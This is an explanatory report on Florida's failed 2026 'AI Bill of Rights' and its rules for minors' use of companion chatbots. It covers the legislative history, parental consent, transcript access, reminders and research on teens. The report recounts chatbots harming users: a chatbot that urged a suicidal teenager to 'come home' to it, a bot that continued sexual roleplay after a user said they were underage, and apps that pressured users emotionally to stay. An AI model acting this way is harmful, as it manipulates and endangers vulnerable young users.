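# Florida's "AI Bill of Rights" of 2026: what it contained, why it failed and what followed

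## The bill, its actors and the law it would have changed

Florida's "Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights" was a 2026 state bill. Its central rule would have barred minors from using companion chatbots, AI systems that act as a friend or confidant, without a parent's consent. Governor Ron DeSantis backed the bill, and the state Senate passed it twice, 35–2 in March and 37–1 in April. The House of Representatives never voted on either version. The first, SB 482, died there on March 13, according to the Florida Senate's *CS/SB 482* (2026), and the second, SB 2-D, on April 29, according to the Florida Senate's *SB 2-D* (2026).

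WLRN's *Florida's 'AI Bill of Rights'* (2026) is a short explainer for general readers on what was in the bill, what had happened to it and what would come next. Liv Caputo wrote it for the Florida Phoenix, a nonprofit news site, which published it on April 20. WLRN, the Miami public radio station, ran it on April 21, a week before the House turned the bill away for the second time.

According to Caputo, Republicans had quarreled over the bill. The House had refused to take it up after the Senate approved it, President Trump wanted states to leave AI to the federal government, and his administration had contacted the House speaker to discourage the bill. Caputo listed provisions for parental consent for minors, reminders to users that a bot is not human, and an opt-out for parents who did not want their children using AI tools at school. Companies would have had 45 days to fix a violation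 and faced fines of $50,000, plus up to $10,000 for a minor whom a platform recklessly let in without consent. DeSantis was about to try again in a four-day special session, but Caputo thought the opposition cast "serious doubt" on his chances.

Caputo's account mostly matches the official description of the bill, but one phrase is imprecise. Caputo wrote that the bill would have banned companion chatbots from speaking to minors without parental consent. According to the Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026), which committee staff prepared in February, platforms would have had to stop minors from opening or keeping accounts unless a parent or guardian agreed. However, "account holder" included people whom the platform merely recognised by a unique identifier, so the two descriptions differ less in practice than they appear to.

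### The people

DeSantis was an unusual champion for the bill by the standards of his party in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Florida AI Bill Fight Previews Paths for GOP Messaging in 2026* (2026) described him as having "carved out a lane as an AI skeptic". His formal case was milder than that description suggests. In the proclamation that put the subject before the special session, DeSantis (2026) acknowledged that AI could improve business and foster innovation, but said that AI platforms had "caused harm to individuals and to society" and that the state had a duty to protect minors in particular.

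Senator Tom Leek, a Republican from Ormond Beach, sponsored SB 482. He told the Senate that there was "an inherent evilness" in letting machines sustain relationships that users believe are real. But in the Florida Senate's press release on the March vote, *Senate Passes Strong Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he praised private innovation and promised not to stand in the way of new technology.

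Ben Albritton presided over the Senate. When DeSantis revived the issue in April, Albritton (2026) told senators in *Special Session Update and Planning* that Senator Brodeur, their president pro tempore, would file a bill identical to Leek's. SB 2-D therefore carries Brodeur's name rather than Leek's.

The most important actor was Daniel Perez, a Miami Republican and speaker of the House. He believed AI regulation should be left to the federal government. He had also "long butted heads with the governor", according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida House Only Addressing Redistricting in Special Session* (2026), so it is hard to separate their policy disagreement from their personal one. Representative Alex Rizo, also a Republican, filed a House counterpart to the bill, HB 1395, but acknowledged that it lacked the speaker's support, according to Local 10's *AI bill on child safety stalls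 in Florida House*.

### How a Florida bill becomes law

A bill in Florida's legislature may start in either the 40-member Senate or the 120-member House. The presiding officer sends it to one or more committees, and if they approve it, it can go to the full chamber. Each chamber must read the bill on three separate days, unless two-thirds of those voting waive the rule, and must then pass it by a majority. In practice, the chambers now read out only the title.

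Both chambers must pass the same text before the governor can sign or veto it, and either may amend a bill the other has passed. The Florida House of Representatives' *The Language of Lawmaking in Florida VIII* (2012), a glossary from the House clerk's office, describes how they resolve differences. If the Senate amends a bill the House has passed, the House can accept the amendment, ask the Senate to drop it, or amend it further. If the chambers agree in principle but still differ on details, their leaders can appoint a conference committee with members from both chambers to work out one version.

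Once both chambers have passed the same text, the governor has seven days to act, or fifteen if the legislature has adjourned. A bill that the governor neither signs nor vetoes in that time becomes law. Two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto, under Article III of the state constitution as reproduced in Floripedia's *Constitution of the State of Florida*. The Senate's votes for the AI bill were well above the two-thirds needed on its side for an override, but the Senate has no comparable remedy when the House, under a speaker who opposes a bill, does not take it up.

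SB 482 officially "died in messages" in March. When one chamber passes a bill, it sends the bill to the other with a formal message. SB 482 reached the House this way on March 5. Its official history shows no House committee referral or reading after that, and the bill died when the regular session ended eight days later.

Bills commonly fail. In the 2011 regular session, the example in the clerk's glossary, members filed 1,850 general bills and 235 became acts. It is less common for a bill to get almost every vote in one chamber and no hearing in the other.

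A bill that dies does not keep its number in another session, according to the Florida Senate's *Glossary*, so supporters had to refile the text as SB 2-D. They could do so in April only because of the special session. The governor can call one by proclamation for up to twenty days, and lawmakers may take up only the subjects the governor names unless two-thirds of each chamber's members agree to add others. DeSantis had called this one in January to redraw Florida's congressional districts. On April 15 he amended the call, moving the session to April 28 through May 1 and adding two subjects, AI and "medical freedom" (vaccines).

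A call of this kind allows the legislature to consider a subject but does not require a vote on it. The constitution imposes a "mandatory duty" to act in a special session held because the legislature failed to redraw its own districts on time, but it has no such rule for a governor's other priorities. In April the House sent the AI bill to the Information Technology Budget & Policy Subcommittee, where it died the next day. Rizo's version had stalled in the same subcommittee earlier in the year.

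### What a companion chatbot does, and the Setzer case

The bill defined a companion chatbot by its behaviour and described it as "capable of meeting a user's social needs". Such a chatbot remembers earlier sessions and the user's preferences and draws on them in later conversations. It also asks about the user's feelings unprompted and keeps up a continuing, personal dialogue, often in the voice of a character. A shop's customer-service bot, by contrast, might answer a question about a parcel and have no further interaction with the user.

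This may be the whole attraction for someone lonely, but it also raises concern. The Senate's staff noted that a system designed to talk like a friend may lead users, especially children and teenagers, to trust it and form a relationship with it. The memory that makes the conversation feel personal is also a detailed record of the user. In written testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) called it "memory that captures a psychiatric profile of our kids".

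Megan Garcia is the mother of Sewell Setzer III, of Orlando, whose death connected the issue to Florida. Setzer downloaded the Character.AI app, which lets users talk with AI characters, in April 2023, according to Legal Newsline. Fortune (2026) reported that he had sexualised conversations with a chatbot based on *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024, at 14, according to the ABA Journal's *Google and chatbot maker settle lawsuit*.

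In October 2024, Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had ties to the company, in federal court in Florida. Hers was the first of several such suits by families. Their claims included negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and product liability, on the theory that a chatbot is a defective product. Judge Anne C. Conway dismissed part of Garcia's case and let the rest proceed. Her ruling also considered whether a chatbot's output counts as speech.

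On September 16, 2025, Garcia testified about her son's death before a US Senate subcommittee on crime (U.S. Senate, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, 2025). She said that the chatbot did not suggest he talk to a person when he confided suicidal thoughts, and that it urged him to "come home" to it. Her testimony included messages from the last night of his life.

Garcia agreed to settle her suit with all the defendants, according to a court filing of January 7, 2026 that Clare Duffy reported for CNN in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The companies also agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas, according to the Associated Press (2026). The filings did not disclose the terms and contained no admission of liability. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) explains that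 Conway dismissed Garcia's case on January 7 and gave the parties 90 days, until early April, to finalise the deal or, for good cause, reopen the suit. In late February, when a law firm was still fighting for a share of the fees, Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* described the settlement as pending.

No jury decided whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death, so anyone who cites the case in favour of the bill is relying on his mother's account and the messages she quoted. These are serious evidence of how one product behaved with one child, but they cannot show how often such cases occur or whether parental consent would have prevented this one.

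### The law already in force

Florida already had laws on most related subjects. The "Florida Digital Bill of Rights" of 2023 lets people see, correct and delete the personal data that a company holds on them, and opt out of its sale. It applies only to businesses with more than $1 billion in worldwide annual revenue that also earn at least half of that revenue from online advertising, run a smart-speaker service, or operate an app store with at least 250,000 programs. It would not cover a start-up that sells chatbot subscriptions. The AI bill's definition of an "artificial intelligence technology company" had no size threshold.

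Section 540.08 of Florida's statutes already forbids the commercial use of a person's name, photograph or other likeness without consent. The person can sue to stop the use and recover damages, and heirs keep the right for 40 years after the person's death. The AI bill would have added likenesses created with generative AI. Since "other likeness" arguably covers those already, the change looks more like a clarification than a new protection.

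The 2024 rule on political advertisements was written specifically for AI. It requires a prominent disclaimer when an advertisement uses generative AI to show a real person doing something they never did, but only if the maker intended to injure a candidate or deceive voters about a ballot issue. The Florida Elections Commission can fine violators up to $2,500 per count.

Florida already restricted what online services aimed mainly at minors may do with children's data, including profiling them and collecting their precise location. A 2024 act also bars children under 14 from holding social media accounts and requires a parent's consent at 14 and 15. It requires websites and apps with a substantial portion of sexual "material harmful to minors" to check that visitors are adults.

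The social media part of that act was clearly the model for the AI bill's chatbot rules. Both require a company to close an account it treats as a minor's for advertising purposes if the required parental consent is missing, and then to delete the personal information. Both also set a $50,000 penalty and $10,000 for the minor. The main difference is age. The AI bill required parental consent up to 18 and had no flat ban for younger children.

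Two technology trade groups, NetChoice and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, sued in October 2024 over the social media law that the bill was modeled on. A federal judge blocked the law in June 2025, but that November the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, allowed Florida to enforce it during the appeal. The appeal was still pending in February 2026, when Leek's bill cleared its last Senate committee.

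## From filing to Senate passage, December 2025 to March 2026

DeSantis announced his plan on December 4, 2025, at The Villages, a large retirement community in central Florida, and promised it would be "very far-reaching" (Costeines, *DeSantis Announces Plan for Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights*, 2025). *Governor Ron DeSantis Announces Proposal for Citizen Bill of Rights* (Governor's Press Office, 2025) listed nine measures on AI and five on data centers, the large computing sites that AI companies depend on.

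Most of DeSantis's nine proposals reached Leek's bill in some form. DeSantis wanted to stop state and local agencies from using DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, or any other Chinese AI tool. Leek turned this into a ban on AI contracts with companies tied to any of seven "foreign countries of concern", including China. The filed bill left out the governor's proposals to stop companies from offering "licensed" therapy or counseling through AI and to stop insurers from denying a claim based on AI alone.

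The parental controls also changed. The Governor's Press Office version let parents read their child's conversations with a large language model (the technology behind general chatbots such as ChatGPT), limit the child's hours and receive alerts about worrying behavior. Leek gave parents similar powers, but only over companion chatbots. He also added the consent requirement, which was not on the governor's list and became the center of the bill.

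### The supporters' case

Leek's main argument was that companion chatbots can deceive people. In the Florida Senate press release on the March vote, he said they "mimic human behavior" and can lead children or vulnerable adults to believe they are dealing with a person. Russon (2026) reported in *Senate passes AI Bill of Rights as lawmakers debate parental opt-out* that Leek said "Come home. Come home, my sweet king" on the Senate floor. The words echo the message that Garcia said a chatbot had sent her son.

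In the press release, Albritton made a similar case and promised not to stand in the way of new technology. He said people have a right to know whether they are talking to a person or a computer, and that it is "not moral" for a computer to advise someone who is seeking mental health treatment. But the governor's ban on AI therapy had been dropped long before. The bill's main protection for an adult who turned to a chatbot for counseling was a notice that the bot was not human.

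The deception argument supports notices better than it supports parental consent. A teenager may know that a character is software and still become attached to it, and an hourly reminder then adds little. The bill relied on parents to protect such teenagers. Leek said senators had heard "devastating testimony" from parents whose children had used companion chatbots, and his bill listed a right to "supervise, access, limit, and control" a minor child's use of AI.

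Supporters also had to explain why Florida should act rather than Congress. In *Mind the Gap*, a commentary for the University of Miami's law review, Martinez described the bill as a response to a gap in federal law, since Congress had considered many AI bills but enacted no comprehensive law. Leek considered it "incumbent upon us" to protect Floridians because the technology was changing so fast.

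DeSantis had spent months warning of an "age of darkness and deceit" if nobody constrained AI, according to *DeSantis’ AI Bill of Rights clears Senate* (Caputo, 2026). At a roundtable in Sarasota on February 4, he said that the state had a responsibility to steer technology toward enhancing human life rather than supplanting it. WUSF's *Florida Senate approves 'AI Bill of Rights'* (2026) quotes him as saying that some of AI's advocates "almost relish" the thought of it displacing people, and "Count me out on that."

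### Two unanimous committees

Leek filed SB 482 on December 22, shortly after President Trump issued his executive order against state AI laws (Jacksonville Today, *AI ‘Bill of Rights’ proposed in Florida Senate*, 2025). The Senate sent the bill to two committees.

The first committee was Commerce and Tourism, which Leek chaired, according to the Florida Senate's *Committee Meeting Expanded Agenda* (2026). It approved the bill 10–0 on January 21. Members of both parties praised the bill's intent, though some encouraged Leek to take a closer look, Creative Loafing Tampa Bay reported. Associated Industries of Florida, a business lobby, "spoke for information only", according to its *Daily Legislative Brief from January 21, 2026* (2026). The Computer and Communications Industry Association, one of the groups suing over Florida's social media law, opposed the bill in a letter to the Senate that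 month.

Leek then replaced the whole text. He filed one replacement on February 16 and another on the afternoon of February 17, according to the Florida Senate. The Appropriations Committee adopted the second replacement on February 18 and approved the bill 18–0. The bill had grown from 23 printed pages to 32.

In their January analysis, Senate staff expected the bill to have no cost to government. In the February analysis, they reported that the attorney general's office wanted $987,062 for four more attorneys and two financial investigators. The bill did not provide the money.

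### What changed in the text

The Florida Senate's *An act relating to the Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights* (2026) has three versions: the text as filed, the committee's February text and the text the Senate passed in March. Nearly all the changes came in the February rewrite.

| Subject | As filed | As passed |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | A system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, for "explicit or implicit objectives" | A system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans define |
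| Companion chatbot | Able to meet a user's social needs, with human-like features and a lasting relationship as examples | Able to meet those needs by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and sustaining a personal dialogue |
| Entertainment chatbots outside the definition | Video games | Video games and theme parks |
| Rights listed | Nine | Twelve |
| Notice that a bot is not human | Pop-up message | Pop-up, other prominent notice or, without a screen, another way of informing the user |
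| Cure period | None | 45 days, if the Department of Legal Affairs grants it |
| Sale or disclosure of users' personal data | Only if deidentified | Also where federal law specifically authorises it (added on the floor) |
| AI tools in schools | No rules | Notice to parents, an opt-out and account access, plus limits before grade 6 (added on the floor) |

Senate staff listed the main changes in February but did not record who had asked for them. The wording of the changes shows only who stood to benefit.

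The new definition of a companion chatbot was probably the most important change. Under the filed text, a general assistant that remembered earlier conversations and spoke in a friendly way was arguably a companion. The rewrite replaced the loose examples with three behaviours joined by "and", so on a literal reading a chatbot had to show all three. This helped the makers of general assistants, but it also meant that a company with a companion app could remove the unprompted questions about feelings and argue that the law no longer applied, even if its users still treated the product as a friend.

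The new definition of AI looks less important. The bill expressly described a companion chatbot as an AI system, so a court would have had good reason to reject a company's argument that a system that writes conversation does not make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions".

Leek's rewrite most obviously benefited theme parks, a major industry in Florida. The filed text already excluded chatbots in video games from the companion rules, and the rewrite extended the exclusion to theme park chatbots, provided they stuck to the park experience and avoided mental health, self-harm and sexual material harmful to minors.

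Two of the three added rights favoured copyright owners. One concerned chatbots that play copyrighted characters without the owner's written consent, and the other concerned generative AI that uses such characters without that consent. The first is clearly relevant to Setzer's case, because the character he talked to came from *Game of Thrones*. The third added right concerned companion chatbots that impersonate living people. But both the filed and passed texts stated that the list created no new rights, which left studios and authors with little to enforce. The rewrite also gave the listed rights to "residents", defined as people who had lived in Florida for more than six of the past twelve months, instead of "Floridians", which the filed text had not defined.

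Every kind of company covered by the bill gained the cure period, including chatbot platforms, other bot operators and AI technology companies. Caputo described it as a new amendment approved on March 4, but it was already in the committee text. Businesses also no longer had to show notices on bots that only their own employees used.

News organisations gained an exception to the rule on AI-generated likenesses for genuine news reports that acknowledge doubts about whether the material is authentic. The filed text expressly applied the likeness rules to government agencies. The rewrite deleted those words, but staff did not include the deletion in their list of substantial changes.

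Some changes made the bill stricter. The filed text required platforms to close certain minors' accounts, and the rewrite extended this to "identifiers", so that the duty would apply even if a child had never formally opened an account. The school rules were new. The Miami Herald called them "late-added" and described them as the state's first framework letting parents opt their children out of AI in class. They would have given schools more work and the makers of classroom AI new duties to parents, but in return those makers' products would have been exempt from the companion chatbot rules.

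### The floor vote and the two dissenters

SB 482 was on the Senate's calendar for February 25, but senators postponed it until March 4, when they took it through both its second and third readings. By then the speaker had made clear that the House would not take up the bill.

Leek offered two amendments, and the Senate adopted both. The Florida Senate's *Senate Amendment* (2026) on personal data allowed sales and disclosures that federal law specifically authorises. This benefited companies with that authorisation, because the earlier text would have conflicted with it.

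The other amendment responded to Erin Grall, a Republican from Vero Beach. The Florida Senate's *Senate Amendment* (2026) numbered 562678 contained her proposal to ban AI instructional tools before grade 6 and let older students use them only if a parent opted in. She told senators that this was "technology that requires information that's sensitive to our child" and that it could profile children, make predictions about them and influence them.

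Leek's replacement, the Florida Senate's *Senate Substitute for Amendment (562678)* (2026), kept the grade 6 cutoff but added three exceptions. Younger children could use the tools if school staff directed and supervised them, if they were learning English and needed translation or similar help, or if they needed support for a documented disability. The exception for supervised use was broad enough that a third-grade teacher could still have run a lesson with an AI tutor, so the ban would mainly have stopped schools from letting young children use the tools on their own.

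Leek also kept the opt-out. If a parent never answered the school's notice, the child could use the tool under Leek's version but not under Grall's opt-in. Grall had a fair point about consistency, because the same bill required a parent's active consent before a child could use a companion chatbot. Leek could reply that the bill's definition of an instructional tool excluded anything designed to simulate friendship, the danger that worried him most, but this did not answer Grall's concern about data.

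The Senate adopted Leek's substitute at 6:20 p.m. and passed the bill 35–2 two minutes later. Both no votes came from Republicans, Grall and Don Gaetz of the Florida Panhandle, so every Democrat who voted supported a bill that a Republican governor had made a priority. Grall's amendment suggests that she wanted stricter rules for schools, not that she objected to regulating AI. Neither WUSF nor Caputo reported a reason for Gaetz's vote.

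### The House companion and the data-center bill

Rizo filed the House version, HB 1395, on January 9. It was identical to the bill Leek had filed in December, according to the Florida Senate's *HB 1395* (2026). On January 15, House leaders assigned it to four committees: the Information Technology Budget & Policy Subcommittee, the Civil Justice & Claims Subcommittee, the State Affairs Committee and the Commerce Committee. None of them heard it, and it died in the Information Technology subcommittee on March 13 (Florida Senate, 2026).

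No House committee considered HB 1395, so the bill never received any of Leek's changes. It still had the broad definition of a companion chatbot, no cure period and no provisions on schools. The House could have passed the Senate's version by taking up SB 482 directly, but representatives who wanted to debate the issue in committee had only the December text. A related House bill, Hunschofsky's HB 659 on interactions with AI, died in a different subcommittee on the same day.

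The governor's data-center proposals fared better in the House than his chatbot rules, which did not get a hearing there. In December, DeSantis had proposed to stop utilities from charging residents more to support very large data centers, deny the projects taxpayer subsidies, let local governments reject them, protect water supplies and keep the centers off agricultural land. Senators handled these matters in a separate bill, SB 484, which addressed the effects of data centers' electricity and water use on other customers, among other issues. It cleared its first committee in January, and the Senate had approved it by the time of the March 4 vote on the AI bill. WUSF reported on March 6 that a similar House bill, HB 1007, had moved through two committees. Neither bill had become law by then.

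## Rules for companion chatbots used by minors

The bill's rules for children, in a proposed section 501.9984 of Florida's consumer protection law, would have applied only to companion chatbots. Makers of other products would not have had to get a parent's consent, show parents anything or remind children to take breaks.

### What counted as a companion chatbot

The Florida Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights* (2026), the text that senators passed on March 4, defined companion chatbots as AI systems that converse in ordinary language, give "adaptive, human-like responses" and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs". On a literal reading, a system had to meet all three further conditions: having memory, asking unprompted emotional questions that went beyond a direct reply to the user, and sustaining a personal dialogue.

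The word "capable" broadened the definition to cover any system that could provide these features, regardless of how a particular child used it. A company could not escape the rules by shipping the features switched off or by showing that most customers used the product for something else.

Four kinds of product were outside the definition:

- chatbots used only for customer service, for a business's internal operations, productivity and analysis, or for source information, internal research and technical assistance
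- characters in video games and theme parks, if they kept to the game or park and avoided certain subjects
- smart speakers, if they did not sustain a relationship across conversations or produce output likely to stir the user's emotions
- AI instructional tools in schools

A dedicated companion app is a fairly easy case. An app that remembers a girl's quarrel with a friend, messages her the next afternoon to ask whether she is still upset, and can keep up a personal conversation meets all three conditions. But the text refers to questions, and some apps put emotional pressure on users without asking any. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about AI chatbots that teenagers had probably written. One user described telling a character that they would be away and getting a reply in which it seemed upset and unwilling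 to let them go. A company whose app produced only statements like this could have argued that the app fell outside the definition. The argument would fail if the app could also ask how the user felt, as most chatbots built for friendship presumably can.

A general assistant with memory is harder to classify. It retains information and can carry on a personal dialogue for months, so its classification depends on whether it asks emotional questions that go beyond a direct response to the user. Suppose a boy asks for help with a chemistry problem and mentions that he has failed two tests. The assistant solves the problem and then asks how he is coping. The company would call this a response to what he wrote, but the attorney general could say it went beyond a direct response. The exclusion for information and technical help would probably not resolve the dispute, since it appears to protect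 only chatbots with no other use.

If general assistants counted as companion chatbots, the consent rule would have reached most teenagers, and a Florida teenager would have needed a parent's permission to use one for schoolwork at home. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 and their parents in autumn 2025, found that 64% of the teenagers used chatbots, including about three in ten who did so daily. More than half had used them to look for information (57%) or get help with schoolwork (54%). Far fewer had used them for casual conversation (16%) or for emotional support or advice (12%).

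Other surveys give very different figures for how many teenagers use companions. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's media, described such use as mainstream in *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025). It surveyed 1,060 teenagers in April and May 2025 and found that 72% had used companions, according to slides by Robb, one of the study's authors. According to *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, a summary by CSBA, California's school boards association, 52% used companions at least a few times a month and 13% did so daily.

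Much of the gap between 72% and 16% probably comes from definitions. *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) notes that estimates like the higher one count general assistants such as ChatGPT as companions when young people use them to talk about their day or share feelings. That may not explain the whole gap, since Pew's respondents could also have had any chatbot in mind when they answered about casual conversation. The researchers were classifying chatbots by use, while the Florida bill classified them by capability. A company can assess capability more easily in advance, because it does not have to read a child's conversations to find out whether the law applies. But the same rule then covers a child who only wants help with algebra and one who talks to a character all night.

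The video-game exclusion could have led studios to handle a child's mention of self-harm poorly, because self-harm was one of the subjects that characters had to avoid. If a player told an innkeeper in a fantasy game that he wanted to hurt himself, and the innkeeper replied with the number of a crisis line, the character would arguably have discussed self-harm and might have lost its exclusion. It would still have had to meet the three conditions to count as a companion, and an innkeeper that kept no memory of players between sessions would not have met them. But a studio whose character did meet them would have had a legal reason to make it change the subject instead of giving the number.

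### Consent and the account holder

The consent rule applied to minors "becoming or being" account holders, so children who already had accounts would also have needed consent from July 1, 2026, when the law was to take effect.

Accounts were a practical basis for the rule because a company can check them at sign-up, put them under a parent's control and later close them. The bill also declared that a platform that let a minor hold an account had entered into a contract, perhaps to present the rule as a limit on children's contracts and not on speech.

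The rule came close to the ban on speaking to minors that WLRN described, because "account holder" included users known only by an identifier, such as a code stored on a phone. But a child could have chatted without a parent's consent on a platform that let guests in without assigning them any identifier. This loophole was small, because a chatbot that cannot recognise a returning child cannot draw on earlier chats with that child, and so loses much of what makes it a companion.

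The bill also left a gap for children who had recently moved to Florida. A person counted as an account holder only if the platform knew or had reason to believe that they were a Florida resident, and residence required six months in the state, so a family that moved to Orlando in April would have had no protection under these rules until the autumn.

The bill set no method for checking a user's age or confirming that the adult who consented was the child's parent. Leek could have borrowed an age check from Florida's 2024 law on sexual websites, which supplied the bill's definition of harmful material. That law lets a site choose between two kinds of check, according to a February analysis by Florida Senate staff. In an "anonymous" check, an independent American company verifies the visitor's age and may not keep the identifying information afterwards. A "standard" check is any commercially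 reasonable method that the site approves.

Martinez expected the consent rule to force platforms to verify ages anyway. That is plausible for a cautious company, but penalties applied only to knowing or reckless violations. A less cautious company could have asked for a birth date, received a false one, and argued that its violation was neither knowing nor reckless. The courts, or the Department of Legal Affairs, which had the power to write detailed rules, would have had to decide whether relying on a birth date that any child can invent is reckless.

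Stricter checks would have had a drawback apart from the First Amendment objections to them. Namvarpour and colleagues describe a user who left a platform after it asked for a face scan, because they feared being hacked or identified.

### The parent's five powers

A parent who consented could:

1. receive copies of all past and present conversations between the child and the chatbot
2. limit the child's time with the chatbot each day
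3. choose the days and hours when the child could use it
4. block the child's contact with other account holders on the platform
5. receive "timely" notice if the child told the chatbot of a desire or intent to harm themselves or others

Only the consenting parent had these powers, so if separated parents disagreed and one consented, the other had no listed right to see the conversations or limit the hours. The bill also did not define "timely", an important omission when the message is about suicide.

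The most intrusive power was the right to copies. A good argument for it is that parents often do not know what their children do with chatbots. In Pew's survey, about half of parents said their teenager used chatbots, compared with 64% of the teenagers themselves. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports a survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 that March. Of those who used chatbots, 17% had seen a reply they felt was not OK or not meant for someone their age. Only a third of this group told a trusted adult about the latest occasion, and 53% said they did not. These figures may understate the problem, because the children who hide the most may well live in families that do not answer surveys. Pew recruited teenagers through their parents, and so did the Common Sense survey, according to SSRS's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026).

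The argument against giving parents copies is that teenagers confide in chatbots largely because the conversations are private. Users in the Reddit study valued that nobody in the conversation could judge them. One tried different pronouns with a chatbot and concluded that their assigned gender did not fit. Under the bill, a consenting parent could have read that exchange. The bill made no exception for older teenagers, conversations about sexuality or complaints about the parent, and it did not require the platform to tell a child that a parent had received copies.

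Kim and colleagues' findings make this harder to resolve. They recruited 284 pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 15, and showed each person two short conversations about a pupil whose ideas had been ignored by classmates. In one, the chatbot talked like a friend ("I care, and I'm always here to listen"). In the other, it was supportive but more impersonal, and said that AI does not experience feelings. Children who preferred the friendlier chatbot had worse family relationships than those who preferred the other (46.6 against 51.9, on a scale where 50 is average). They also reported more anxiety (51.3 against 44.9). This is a correlation from a single survey, and the parents supplied the family scores. But it suggests that the children most attracted to a chatbot friend are often those who get on less well at home. These children may have the most to lose if a parent reads everything,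 but they may also most need an adult to notice that something is wrong.

Self-harm alerts are easier to defend than copies of conversations, because they warn a parent of the most urgent danger and leave the rest of the conversation private. But they would miss other problems that a parent could catch in a transcript. One user in the Reddit study said that a bot continued with sexual language and unwanted physical contact in a roleplay after the user had disclosed being underage. Full access seems reasonable for an 11-year-old and much less so for a 17-year-old, but the bill treated them alike.

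### One account, from sign-up to closure

If the bill had taken effect, a 15-year-old Florida resident who gave her real age to a companion app would have needed a parent's consent to sign up. Her mother could have consented, limited her to an hour a day and asked for alerts. The app would have had to tell the girl at the start of each conversation that the chatbot was not human and that she should take a break. It would also have had to repeat this at least once every hour, though she would rarely have seen the second reminder under her mother's limit.

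By September she has lost interest. If she asks the platform on Monday, September 14, to close her account, it has five business days, until September 21. If her mother asks that day instead, it has ten business days, until September 28. The bill copied both deadlines from the 2024 social media law. The extra week for a parent's request may be there so that the company can confirm who is asking.

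The platform would then have had to permanently delete all the personal information it held in connection with the account, except what another law required it to keep. The bill did not define personal information in this part, but a record of a teenager's private conversations would surely have qualified. A parent who wanted to keep that record would have had to ask for copies before the account closed.

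Now suppose the girl had claimed to be 22. The platform opens the account without consulting anyone, and there are no parental controls. The bill's closure rule applies only if the platform itself treats the account as a minor's when it targets content or advertising. If it does so on the day she signs up and notifies her at once, she has 90 days, until November 1, to dispute the closure. The bill did not make clear whether she could keep chatting in the meantime. The ban on minors "being" account holders suggests that the platform should suspend her, but the closure would take effect only when the 90 days ran out. The bill also did not specify what she would have to prove to "effectively dispute" the decision.

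This trigger gave companies a reason not to sort their users by age, for advertising or anything else, because a platform that never did so would never have had to close an account in this way. It would still have broken the general consent rule if it knowingly or recklessly let a child stay on the platform.

The bill would have given the right to request an account's closure to the "consenting" parent, so a parent who discovered an account their child had opened secretly would not have had that right. The parent could still have told the company the child's age. The company would then have known that a minor was using its platform without parental consent, and would have risked a fine if it did nothing, but the ten-day deadline would not have applied to the parent's request.

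Closing an account can also be hard on the child. One user in the Reddit study reported having a panic attack after waking up to find a chatbot site down. Another had relied on an app to manage their mental health and lost access because of an age limit. Several users accepted limits for minors, including a block on sexual material, but objected to losing everything at once. Namvarpour and colleagues recommend that platforms give users technical and emotional support when they leave. The bill set deadlines for closing accounts but did not require such support.

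### Do reminders help?

The start-of-conversation and hourly notices applied to every minor's account, with or without a parent's consent. California's law requires a similar reminder every three hours. Florida's hourly reminder had to appear "by default", which implies that someone could turn it off, but the bill did not specify who.

The notice said that the chatbot is not human and that the child should take a break. The first statement is useful only to users who do not know it or tend to forget it, and most people seem to know it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people discussed policy issues with a chatbot. Of the 509 who saw no AI label, 98% knew afterwards that they had talked with a chatbot, compared with 99% of those who saw one. About 30% of the unlabelled group remembered seeing a label anyway, so people may not pay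 labels much attention. However, a single conversation about policy is very different from months with an affectionate character, and the result does not rule out that some children become confused.

More importantly, Namvarpour and colleagues found that knowing a chatbot is artificial does not always protect the user. One user knew the chatbot was not real but still felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot. Others described grief when a familiar character changed. The researchers used an AI model to pick out posts that teenagers had probably written. It was right about 91% of the time in a test on 1,000 posts, but nobody verified the users' ages. The researchers also searched for terms connected with attachment and distress, so they cannot estimate how common these reactions are. Still, the posts show that users sometimes become attached to a chatbot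 while fully aware that it is artificial, which is enough to cast doubt on the theory behind the notice.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo go further, arguing in a February 2026 opinion paper that reminders may do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises the paper. They point out that people may confide in a chatbot precisely because it is not human and will not mock them or tell the whole school. Confiding strengthens their attachment to the chatbot, so a reminder might deepen it. The researchers also worry that lonely people will feel lonelier when told again that their only source of support is not a person. In the most extreme case, they fear, a user might think of suicide as a way to join the chatbot in its own reality.

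Many of the children who saw the notices would have been isolated. In the 2026 Common Sense Media survey, 45% of the AI users who felt lonely often or sometimes had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, compared with 31% of those who rarely or never felt lonely. But Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argued from related research and did not test the effect of an hourly reminder on teenagers. They called for more research on when to send reminders and when to pause them.

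The best evidence in favour of disclosure comes from Kim and colleagues' experiment. Children rated a chatbot that acknowledged having no feelings as less human-like than a friendlier one, and felt less emotionally close to it (2.83 out of 5, against 3.62). They also trusted it somewhat less (3.64 against 3.95). Their ratings of the two chatbots' helpfulness did not differ by a statistically significant amount. Changing how a chatbot talks can therefore probably reduce attachment without making it useless.

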